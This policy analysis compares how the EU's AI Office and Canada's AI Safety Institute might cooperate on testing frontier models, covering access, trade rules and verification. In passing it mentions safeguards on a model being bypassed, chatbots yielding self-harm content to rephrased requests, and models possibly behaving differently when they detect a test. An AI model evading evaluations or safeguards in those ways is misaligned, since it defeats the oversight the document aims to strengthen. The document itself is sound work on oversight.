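Much of the institute's research needs no special permission from developers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists 13 government-directed projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. Researchers can do much of this work with models that anyone can download or pay to use. Ordinary paid access does not usually let them test a model before release or without its safeguards, and it doesn't include the developer's internal records.

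The institute also tests models with other governments. It contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, and it helped publish joint test results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of a leading model under its own name alone. The "transparent evaluations" promised in the new strategy would therefore be a real change if the institute carries them out.

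The institute depends on agreements with companies for closer access. The ministerial briefing mentions a memorandum of understanding with Cohere as part of an effort to work with industry on safety research and testing. The government does not seem to have published the text, so outsiders can't tell two things an official in Brussels would want to know: whether Cohere must provide models before release, and whether the institute may share its findings with anyone else.

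The institute got access to OpenAI's documents after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrying interactions but had not told the police. After a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Solomon said the company would set up a direct contact with the federal police and refer users in distress to local services, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. He also said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model, Global News reported.

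On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) also quotes his earlier warning to the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down". Protocols are a company's procedures, and reading them does not test its model. The report does not appear to be public. The episode shows that a minister can get a company to share its procedures without a statute, at least when public anger is high and the company has reason to fear new legislation.

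The institute has made more specific plans with other governments than with the EU. In July 2026 it signed a memorandum with its Korean counterpart, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In October Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership, under which they will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluations", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The EU-Canada statement of December 2025 mentions neither coordinated evaluations nor staff exchanges.

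The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the AI Office's safety unit have, however, contributed to the same series of guidance posts, as have French and Singaporean bodies. The institute's post on reporting test results, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The institute's staff write that evaluators could securely send even methods for defeating a model's safeguards to members of the International Network. The AI Office represents the EU in that network, so the institute has already accepted in principle that sensitive findings like the Montréal team's could go to Brussels.

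### The two systems compared

| | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act; providers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance | No AI statute; a voluntary code, plus general laws on privacy, competition and other subjects |
| Models covered | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | No legal category of models; the voluntary code is for advanced generative systems |
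| Who tests | Providers of models with systemic risk, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Developers if they choose; the institute by agreement, or using publicly available models |
| Power to compel | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model | None for the institute; privacy regulators can demand evidence in their own investigations |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specific to unsafe models; Québec privacy fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
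| Incident reporting | Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents | No general duty for AI incidents; privacy law requires reports of some data breaches |
| Publication of results | Full Model Reports go to the AI Office; the Code calls for public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | No duty; the institute has published some joint results and guidance |

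The difference is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. The Commission has not publicly used its power to test a model, and it has fined no provider under the AI Act. Canada's privacy regulators have weaker powers, but they got OpenAI to change its training data before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for models. However, they could act only because the problem involved personal data. Canada has no comparable regulator for a model's ability to break into networks.

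### Cohere under both systems

Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models to businesses and governments. It has signed both the Canadian code and the EU's Code of Practice. In November 2026, Cohere and the Canadian government also joined the Paris Call for AI safety and security (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Cohere's commitments look much the same in Canada and the EU, but its legal position differs between them.

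In Canada, Cohere has to follow privacy, competition and other general laws. It has agreed to work with the institute, though no statute requires it to. Bill C-34 might add duties for chatbots that its customers build on its models. Whether Cohere itself would have any of these duties depends on regulations that the government has not yet written.

In the EU, Cohere has the basic duties of any provider of general-purpose models. It would also have to test any of its models that carries systemic risk, but no public source settles whether any does.

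Cohere has merged with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and the Canadian and German governments have announced support for its growth, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, so the merged group will need one if the Toronto company remains the models' provider, but not if a German company in the group now places them on the EU market as their provider. The AI Office would supervise the models in either case.

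If the Montréal team found a serious hacking ability in a Cohere model already on sale in Canada and the EU, the institute could tell the company and advise the minister, but Cohere would decide what to do. In the EU, the same finding could lead to designation and then to binding orders.

The AI Office would also have to consider the Canadian government's interest in Cohere. Ottawa has awarded the company C$240 million to help finance a data centre project (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025, *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies*). The national strategy presents Cohere as a Canadian champion, and the department that wrote the strategy also houses the institute. This doesn't prove that the institute would favour Cohere, but under its own guidance, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias. The AI Office would need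 to check a result that cleared a Cohere model more carefully than one that found it dangerous.

### Why Canada has chosen a lighter approach

Solomon mainly argues that Canada is too small to act alone. Osman and Hemmadi report that he has warned against "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and said "Canada can't regulate alone" while the United States and China reject new rules. His argument has some merit, because most of the strongest models come from those two countries, and a developer could delay a Canadian release more easily than a European one. Vass Bednar, who directs a think tank on economic sovereignty, adds that Canada fears American retaliation and damage to trade negotiations, a reason ministers are less likely to give.

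The government also wants more businesses to use AI. According to the strategy, only 12% used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the target for 2034 is 60%. Heavy regulatory requirements could make models more expensive or delay their arrival. But the strategy places Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and treats low trust as one of the main obstacles to adoption. On that reasoning, credible safety rules could help the government reach its target.

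The argument about acting alone has weakened. The EU already regulates general-purpose models, and a Canadian law that accepted the documents providers prepare for Brussels would add little work for them. Solomon also now appears to accept binding rules if other countries adopt them too. In September 2026, The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that Canada was advocating with its partners for "regulation on AI safety and reliability".

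Supporters of Canadian legislation can cite the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, which says that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. They can also cite the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, in which researchers tried to get self-harm content from several chatbots by rephrasing their requests. Google's Gemini app produced usable material about a fictional 14-year-old in two of six attempts, while Anthropic's Claude refused every time. Six attempts are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they are enough to show that users' protection depends on which company they choose. The centre concludes that the law should set minimum standards.

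This evidence best supports rules on chatbots, which Bill C-34 would provide. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details. The audit provides much less evidence about hacking or weapons. The better argument for requiring tests for those dangers is that otherwise the Canadian government may learn of them only when a company chooses to report them.

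Even if Canada legislates, it is unlikely to copy the AI Act. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, thought the December 2025 agreements showed a sincere wish to cooperate, but said Canada was not going to "just adopt European regulations wholesale". CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers' meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025) also quotes Solomon as saying the deals were not about "picking sides" between Europe and the United States. The 2026 bills support Daley's reading because they deal with privacy and online harm, where Canada has its own legal traditions, and contain no counterpart to the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

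### What the difference means for cooperation

The AI Office contributes legal powers to the partnership, and the Canadian institute contributes mainly researchers and the goodwill of companies. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small and could use help from Canadian researchers. The institute could benefit from the documents that providers have to write for the EU. A provider could give Canada a copy of its Model Report with little extra work, but the AI Office can't simply pass the report on because it has to respect confidentiality.

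Findings from voluntary tests are harder to share than research. A company may open its models to the institute because the institute cannot punish it, and may refuse next time if the findings go to an EU regulator that can impose fines. Refusal is less likely from a provider that has signed the Code's safety chapter and whose model carries systemic risk, since its Model Report must already include reports by outside evaluators. It is more likely from a smaller developer, for whom a Canadian finding could lead to designation and new duties. The institute would do well to agree with each company, before testing starts, on what it may send to the regulator.

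Voluntary access has one clear advantage over the EU's legal powers, which is that a developer can invite the institute in while a model is still under development, when the AI Office's authority is in dispute. A warning at that stage is more useful than one after release. But the developer can also withdraw the invitation. OpenAI shared its protocols after a mass shooting and a minister's threat, and the AI Office cannot base its plans on cooperation that comes about this way. A published agreement guaranteeing the institute access to a developer's models for several years would be more useful to both sides.

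## Choosing how far the cooperation should go

At a minimum, the AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute could compare how they test AI models for hacking ability. At the other extreme, the EU and Canada could sign a treaty that commits the EU to recognise Canadian assessments. Canada has tried some of the steps in between with other governments, and its experience suggests what each would achieve with the EU.

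### Five forms of cooperation

The table starts with the lightest commitment and ends with the heaviest.

| Form | Instrument needed | What it saves | What it costs | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | A memorandum, or nothing formal | Building the same test twice | Staff time; the risk of a leak | One side runs a test that the other designed |
| Exchanging findings | A confidentiality arrangement, and sometimes the provider's consent | Time lost before the other side learns of a danger | Secure handling; companies may become less open | Findings arrive before publication, and the recipient follows them up |
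| Testing together | A memorandum or administrative arrangement, plus a test plan and access to the model | Computing time and scarce specialists | Long discussions about every setting | A joint report that also covers disagreements |
| Reliance | No treaty, but a right to read the full report | Repeating some or all of a test | Staff to check the work; blame if it is wrong | A regulator cites the result in a decision and explains its weight |
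| Mutual recognition | A treaty, or a protocol to one | A second assessment | Years of negotiation; no right to disagree in individual cases | A company sells in both markets after one assessment |

Methods are the easiest to exchange because they reveal little about any particular company. The Montréal team could send the AI Office its hacking exercises, scoring rules and the tools it gave the model, and the Office could run the same test on another model. Canada agreed to this kind of exchange with South Korea in July 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the two countries' institutes will exchange information on methods and tools and consult each other regularly under their memorandum. The main danger is a leak, since a developer that has seen the exercises can train its model to pass them.

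Findings are more sensitive because they concern a named model, and the details may help criminals misuse it. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by publishing whatever is safe. Canada, France, Finland and the Netherlands were among nine countries that agreed in November 2026 to release non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Montréal team could then publish the model's score and keep the exercises secret, and the AI Office would know whether to ask for more. No EU institution is listed as a signatory, but the AI Office could still use the same format.

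The EU and Canada have already tested models together, alongside other members of the International Network. Both took part in the network's multilingual exercise, which measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The Commission also has a bilateral precedent in the "administrative arrangement" on AI safety it concluded with Singapore in November 2024. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, lists joint testing of general-purpose models for their capabilities, limitations and risks. Roberto Viola, the head of the directorate-general that contains the AI Office, signed for the EU. Canada could ask for the same terms,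 which go well beyond the "bilateral engagement" it obtained in December 2025.

Reliance would take the least paperwork of the three more ambitious forms of cooperation, but none of Canada's arrangements with Britain, Australia, France or Germany publicly provides for it. That may be because reliance depends on trust in a particular piece of work. A joint test is a sensible way to prepare for reliance, because an official who helped to plan a test knows how hard the testers tried and where the result is weak.

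Mutual recognition suits products that an assessor can pass or fail. A general-purpose model has no pass mark, so the EU and Canada would first have to agree on one.

### Canada's partnerships with Britain and Australia

Canada and the United Kingdom agreed to work together on AI safety in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), their plans included secondments, priority access to a new British computing facility and joint research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns protecting the social systems in which people use AI. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers also promised to create ways to share expertise on testing and to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

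The two governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office lists three areas of action:

- **Standards.** They will help develop interoperable security standards so that others can recognise and adopt good practices. This does not commit either country to accept the other's test results.
- **Information.** They will improve the way they share information, including through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with no EU members, for sensitive reports. They will also share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.
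- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

In 2024 ministers said they would "put measures in place" for secondments. In 2026 they were still exploring staff exchanges, which suggests that few people, if any, had moved between the institutes.

Canada's memorandum with Australia is more useful as a model because the full text is public. Under the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the two countries may exchange information on evaluations, jointly research testing tools and exchange staff. They must name contact points within 30 days and write a workplan within 180. The memorandum came into effect when the last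 official signed it. If that was around its publication on 5 March, the workplan was due in early September. The two governments do not have to publish the workplan, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether they met the deadline.

The memorandum creates no legal duties. Each side pays its own costs and can leave with six months' notice. Each should keep what it receives confidential and try to give reasonable notice before passing it on, but neither can sue over a breach. The text does not authorise exchanging information that either government has classified for security reasons. If Canada and the EU used the same terms, the Montréal team could send Brussels an ordinary test report. The team would need another arrangement to share a finding that the Canadian government had classified, as it might if the model could break into a power grid.

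### What a member state can agree, and what only the Commission can

Of Canada's agreements with individual EU countries discussed here, only its September 2024 declaration with France clearly commits both sides to work on evaluation. In the text published by the Government of Canada, the two countries expected the Canadian institute and France's national centre for AI evaluation to improve knowledge of how to evaluate advanced systems. They also pointed to a call for joint research projects. The French National Research Agency would fund the French side, and Canada's three research councils and IVADO, a Montréal-based AI research consortium, would fund the Canadian side.

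Germany and Canada have concentrated on industry. When they announced a digital alliance in December 2025, the Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada's Minister Solomon and Germany's Minister Wildberger* (2025) listed AI safety as one of eight possible subjects for a declaration on AI. When ministers signed the declaration in February 2026, the stated focus was secure computing, research and its commercial use, and training skilled people. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions one possible safety project, cooperation with LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada's memorandum with Spain in May 2026 also emphasised computing and the use of AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty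 King Felipe VI of Spain* (2026).

A member state can offer Canada things that the AI Office cannot. It can commit its own research councils and laboratories. It can also cooperate through its intelligence services, because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties. Its evaluators may also get voluntary access to a model more easily if they have no power to fine the company.

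But France and Germany cannot decide what a test result means under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which only the Commission enforces. A member state also cannot conclude a trade agreement with Canada on mutual recognition, because the EU negotiates those as a bloc. If French and Canadian evaluators tested a model together, France would have to send the report to the Commission, which would still decide how to interpret it. Working through France might be worthwhile if the French centre had access or expertise that the AI Office lacked, but it would not replace a direct arrangement with the Commission.

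### What Canada can take from the Oxford study

The most developed plan for cooperation between the AI Office and a foreign institute concerns Britain. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes four possible levels of cooperation. Collaboration means that staff from both bodies work on a common problem. Coordination means that each body adapts its own work to fit the other's. Communication means sharing information without expecting the other to change anything, and separation means working alone. The choice depends mainly on how sensitive the information is, how urgent the problem is and whether one body could solve it by itself.

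They suggest collaboration on standards and on joint tests of models already on the market. For other evaluation work, they prefer coordination, such as agreeing on who tests which models and meeting regularly to interpret results. They recommend communication for risk monitoring and incidents, and separation for tests that need sensitive information or privileged access to a model.

Much of this would work for Canada. Like the British institute, the Canadian one is not a regulator, so the same precautions apply when it deals with the AI Office. Joint tests of released models need no special access. Meetings to interpret results would cost little, and the two bodies could pay for researchers to spend time in each other's offices.

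The proposed division of labour would be harder to apply to Canada. The brief suggests that the British institute might lead research into new test methods and the most advanced capabilities, because it focuses on foundational science and technical safety research. By March 2025 it had also evaluated 16 models and worked with its American counterpart on testing before release, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. The Canadian institute has no comparable public record, so it would be a weaker choice for that role. It has more to offer in languages other than English and in academic research. One project in its research programme uses statistics to estimate how often very rare failures occur. If a model fails once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of detecting the failure.

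Two other proposals are poor guides for Canada. The brief lists mutual recognition of evaluation results but does not explain how it would work, and in Canada's case nobody has set the common standard it would need. The advice to keep sensitive testing separate should not extend to the results. It makes sense for the Montréal team to run a dangerous hacking test alone, since each additional participant makes a leak more likely, but if the model succeeds, the AI Office needs to know.

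### Whether memoranda lead to anything but meetings

Critics often complain that nobody has to carry out agreements of this kind. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA made this complaint about the Paris declaration. The evidence from Canada's bilateral arrangements is mixed.

The partnership with Britain has produced funded research. After Canada pledged C$1 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, four Canadian teams joined the project in February 2026. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with computing resources and expert support, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. This is a small result, given that the Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million in its first round. The money pays for research, not for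 tests of particular models. The British and Canadian institutes have also helped to test models together, but through the International Network.

Australia and Canada produced their best-known joint work before they had a memorandum. In July 2025 they published a research agenda on AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). The European Commission and France also supported it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* includes among its priorities finding ways to detect whether someone has secretly removed a model's safeguards. Officials in Brussels would need such methods to know whether the model on sale is the one tested in Montréal. However, the agenda only lists research questions, and its supporters are not obliged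 to pursue them.

Similarly, France and Canada announced their research call two months before their declaration. The German declaration has little to do with testing, so it can't settle the question.

The critics are largely right that a memorandum does not by itself produce joint work. In the British case, results came when Canada committed money to a specific project, and in the Australian case, two governments took the lead on a defined task. A memorandum still has some use, though, and it costs almost nothing. It sets out whom staff should call and how they should handle what they receive, which matters most when a team has just found something dangerous.

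The AI Office and the Canadian institute should therefore aim for a joint test rather than another general promise to cooperate. They can use the legal form of the Singapore arrangement, which the Commission has already accepted, and copy the deadlines and confidentiality terms from the Australian memorandum. They should add the name of the person responsible on each side, a budget and a date for publishing the results. For the first test, they could choose a model already on sale in both markets, so they would not have to wait for its provider to grant special access.

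## Getting access to the model and verifying what was tested

A test of a model already on sale measures only the product customers use. To find out how much hacking ability the underlying model has, the Montréal team needs access that only the provider can give. Officials in Brussels then have to verify the result.

### What each kind of access can show

The weights in the table are the model's parameters.

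| Access | What the evaluator can do | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as any customer would | The product gave a dangerous answer on a certain date | The model lacks the ability |
| Interface with safeguards removed | Test the model without filters or trained refusals | The model can do the task, or probably can't | The product on sale is equally dangerous |
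| Internal reasoning and logs | Read the steps behind an answer and the record of tools used | Why an attempt failed | The written steps are a full account of the calculation |
| Weights | Run, retrain and examine the model on the evaluator's own computers | What a thief or a skilled user could make of the model | The provider's servers are running the same file |
| Company documents | Read training records, internal test results and safety procedures | How the provider trained and tested the model | How the model behaves |

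Public access is better for proving a danger than for ruling one out. If the Montréal team gets a working attack from a chatbot that anyone can buy, the finding is valid regardless of what the team couldn't see. But if the chatbot refuses, the team can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request.

*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards added for general use. A test of Fable through its public interface therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. Within days of Fable's release, someone found a narrow way around the safeguards. *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Anthropic later said the same method worked on other AI models. A low score on a test run before that discovery would have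 been a poor guide to what users could do afterward.

A provider can switch off safeguards that filter from outside the model, but refusals learned in training are part of the weights. To remove those, the provider usually has to supply a separately trained version. That version gives the best estimate of the model's ability. Because it is a different file from the one on sale, the provider should document how the two are related.

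Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often show customers only a summary of those steps. With the full steps and the logs, the Montréal team could see whether the model failed because the exercise was too hard, because it recognised a forbidden request or because a tool crashed. Only the first reason is evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Company documents, such as the protocols that OpenAI gave the Canadian institute, cannot replace testing a model, but a provider's records are often the only way to learn how much computing power went into training it.

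To test a model's hacking ability, it usually makes sense for evaluators to request an interface without safeguards, along with the model's full reasoning and logs. Holding the weights gives evaluators more freedom, but they must then protect the weights from theft.

### The Commission can demand access, and Canada has to ask

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The article also allows the European Commission to request access to the model through an API, which lets one program use another, or through other technical means, including source code.

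The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission request internal access to a model, including its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators are using it, and can request all the access that the provider's own employees have. Its decision requesting access must name the tools, components and deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider can't comply by offering an interface that answers one request a minute.

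The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to demand weights when access through an interface would be enough. A provider might also argue that the regulation goes further than the Act, which mentions source code but not weights. That argument looks weak, because the Act gives source code only as an example of the means available.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This helps keep the exercises secret, but it leaves the evaluators' own record as the only one.

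Before appointing Canadians as outside experts, the Commission would have to assess their security procedures, so a Canadian team would need sound procedures in place before seeking this work. The provider could object to the appointment, giving its reasons, and the Commission could end the appointment if the experts failed to protect confidential information.

Nobody yet knows how well any of this works, since the Commission has not publicly used Article 92.

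The Canadian institute can ask for the same kinds of access, but the developer decides whether to grant it. A written agreement should therefore specify the kind of access, its duration and whether the developer may log the questions. Without a clause on logging, a developer could collect the Montréal team's exercises during the first test and make the second one worthless.

### Trade rules on source code

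Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Software companies worry that a government will demand it as a condition of entering a market and pass it to a local competitor, and trade negotiators have responded by banning such demands.

Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which Canadians call CUSMA, contains a ban of this kind. None of the three countries may require access to source code owned by a company from either of the others as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

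Canada would probably break this rule if it made every American developer deposit its source code before selling a model. A Canadian law that let a regulator demand the code of a particular model under investigation would fit the exception. The Canadian AI Safety Institute might not be able to rely on the exception, because it is a research body with no power to investigate. Its voluntary arrangements do not break the rule, because the article covers only what governments require.

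Sharing the code would be harder. The exception allows disclosure to the regulator that demands it, so Canada would have little basis for passing American source code to the EU without the owner's consent. Because the EU is not a party to CUSMA, the AI Office can make its own request to an American provider without breaching that agreement.

The Digital Trade Agreement between Canada and the EU will probably contain a similar ban. A Commission release from March 2026, reprinted by EACCNY, listed a ban on forced transfers of source code among the agreement's aims. *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit* (Kroet, 2026) reported that source code protection was still unsettled in August. Negotiators have since finished, but lawyers are still checking the text. In *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, Geist (2026) does not expect the text to be released for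 months, but he thinks it will follow the template of the EU's two earlier digital trade agreements.

An exception for regulators is likely, because the EU's recent trade agreements generally include one. The Council of the EU has also instructed negotiators to preserve the autonomy the EU needs to carry out its digital policies. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists cybersecurity and national security among the areas Canada will remain able to regulate. AI safety is not on that list, though a test of a model's hacking ability could reasonably count as cybersecurity. Some in industry policy circles wanted the agreement to allow less disclosure. *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, warned against "backdoors in source code disclosure".

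The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, published in January (European Union, 2026), generally does not cover information that a government already holds. If Canada's agreement with the EU has the same limit, it should not affect how the AI Office handles a Model Report it already holds.

It is less clear whether weights count as source code, though in the ordinary meaning of the term they don't. Programmers write and read source code, while training produces weights that nobody can read as instructions. Weights are also not an algorithm expressed in source code, because the program that runs a model can be quite short and would work with different weights. The Commission's regulation supports this reading by listing source code and weights separately, but it would not bind a CUSMA dispute panel.

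A provider could object that the weights determine most of what a model does and are the provider's most valuable secret, so a ban that left them out would defeat its own purpose. That is a fair complaint about the drafting, but it doesn't change the ordinary reading of Article 19.16, which lets governments demand the weights even though it protects a less valuable asset. No published ruling appears to have settled the matter, but Canada and the EU could settle it between themselves with a short joint interpretation when they publish their agreement.

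Evaluators have less at stake here than providers do, because they learn about a model's hacking ability by running it and seldom need its source code.

### Who obtained the restricted models in 2026

In practice, an American company or the American government can cut off access to the strongest models regardless of Canadian or EU law. Canada and the EU learned this in 2026, when Anthropic limited its Mythos models to selected organisations because of the models' hacking ability.

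About 50 partners had access to the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that the Canadian government was among them. It received the model through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a national cyber defence agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

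Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure it complied. According to Fortune (2026), Carney said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers. Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called it a "massive wake-up call".

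American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 selected companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Canadians could use Fable 5 again by 2 July.

The EU waited longer for Mythos 5. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the model and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

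The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access. Canada had obtained the earlier version with no law comparable to the AI Act.

A similar order from Washington could force a provider to break either American or EU law if the AI Office demanded access under Article 92. The Commission could fine the company or keep its model off the European market, but neither step would let anyone test the model.

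The Canadian and European recipients were also cyber defence agencies, not the bodies meant to cooperate on AI safety. Solomon said the model would help Canada's cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities and better protect government services and infrastructure. That is a different task from measuring how dangerous the model is. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the AI Office should find out whether the terms of access let these agencies share the model, or at least what they learned from it.

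The Montréal team can partly protect itself against losing access. It should save its logs as it works, in case access ends during a test. It can also develop its exercises on a model with public weights, because no government can take back a copy the team has already downloaded.

### Verifying the result

After the team sends its test report to Brussels, the AI Office first needs to check that the version tested is the version in use. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. With the standard SHA-256 method, the string has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same string.

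The provider calculates the fingerprint of the weights while the team watches, or the team calculates it if it holds the weights itself. The team includes the fingerprint in its report. Later, the AI Office has the provider calculate the fingerprint of the file on its European servers. If the two fingerprints match, the files are identical.

Software companies have long used fingerprints to show that a download is genuine, so providers could use them for model weights now. But a provider could show inspectors one file and run another. An inspector with access to the hosting infrastructure can reduce that risk. Some chips can also measure the software they load and sign a statement about it. Cloud companies already sell this service, known as remote attestation, but using it to prove to a government which model is serving the public is still mostly at the research stage.

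Providers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed copy has a new fingerprint even if it behaves almost identically. The report should therefore list every approved copy and explain how the provider made it. If evaluators have only the public interface, they can send the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. This may reveal a substitution, but it can't prove a match because answers vary by chance. Even if the files match exactly, some doubt remains because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

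The team should also record the settings and safeguards: the standing instructions and tools it gave the model, the number of attempts, the limit on computing time, the randomness setting and the filters that were on. It can calculate a fingerprint of this record in the same way. Evaluators already keep such records, but not always in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. If the Montréal team allowed the model 50 attempts at each exercise and the Brussels team allowed one, they could get very different scores from identical weights.

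Officials may also have to check a claim about training compute, because a provider just below 10^25 operations has a strong reason to stay there. They can compare the provider's total with its hardware records. The invented 110-billion-parameter model needed about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose its provider used 5,000 chips for 38 days, that each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training used 40% of that speed:

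5,000 × (38 × 86,400 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.6 × 10^24

The records support the claim. If they showed the same chips at work for 70 days, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. There could be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or work on another model, but the AI Office should ask for it. Invoices from a cloud company are also a useful check, because the model's provider doesn't write them.

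Officials can do this arithmetic today if they have the documents. Researchers have also proposed chips that record the computations they run, and methods for rerunning short stretches of training to confirm that a developer trained a model as described. Regulators cannot yet rely on either for the largest models.

To show that nobody altered the results afterwards, the team can keep a tamper-evident log. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it:

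fingerprint of entry 3 = hash(entry 3 + fingerprint of entry 2)

If someone later changes entry 3, its fingerprint and every one after it will change. The team sends the last fingerprint to Brussels on the day the test ends, so any later change to the log can be detected. Web browsers already rely on closely related logs to expose false website certificates. The method costs almost nothing, but it doesn't appear to be routine in AI evaluation.

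Such a log can't show that its entries were true when written or that the team recorded every run. A team could test a model ten times and log only the most striking result. To guard against this suspicion, the team can send the AI Office a fingerprint of its test plan before testing starts and the plan itself afterwards.

The last step is to repeat part of the test. The AI Office should choose the exercises at random, and only after it has received the report, so that nobody knows in advance which ones it will check. If 10% of the results are wrong and each error would show on a rerun, the chance of finding at least one in 20 exercises is:

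1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

If only 2% are wrong, the chance of finding an error falls to about one in three. A small sample is therefore good at catching a careless or dishonest report but may miss errors when there are only a few. One different answer does not prove an error, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Officials need to run each exercise several times and compare the scores statistically.

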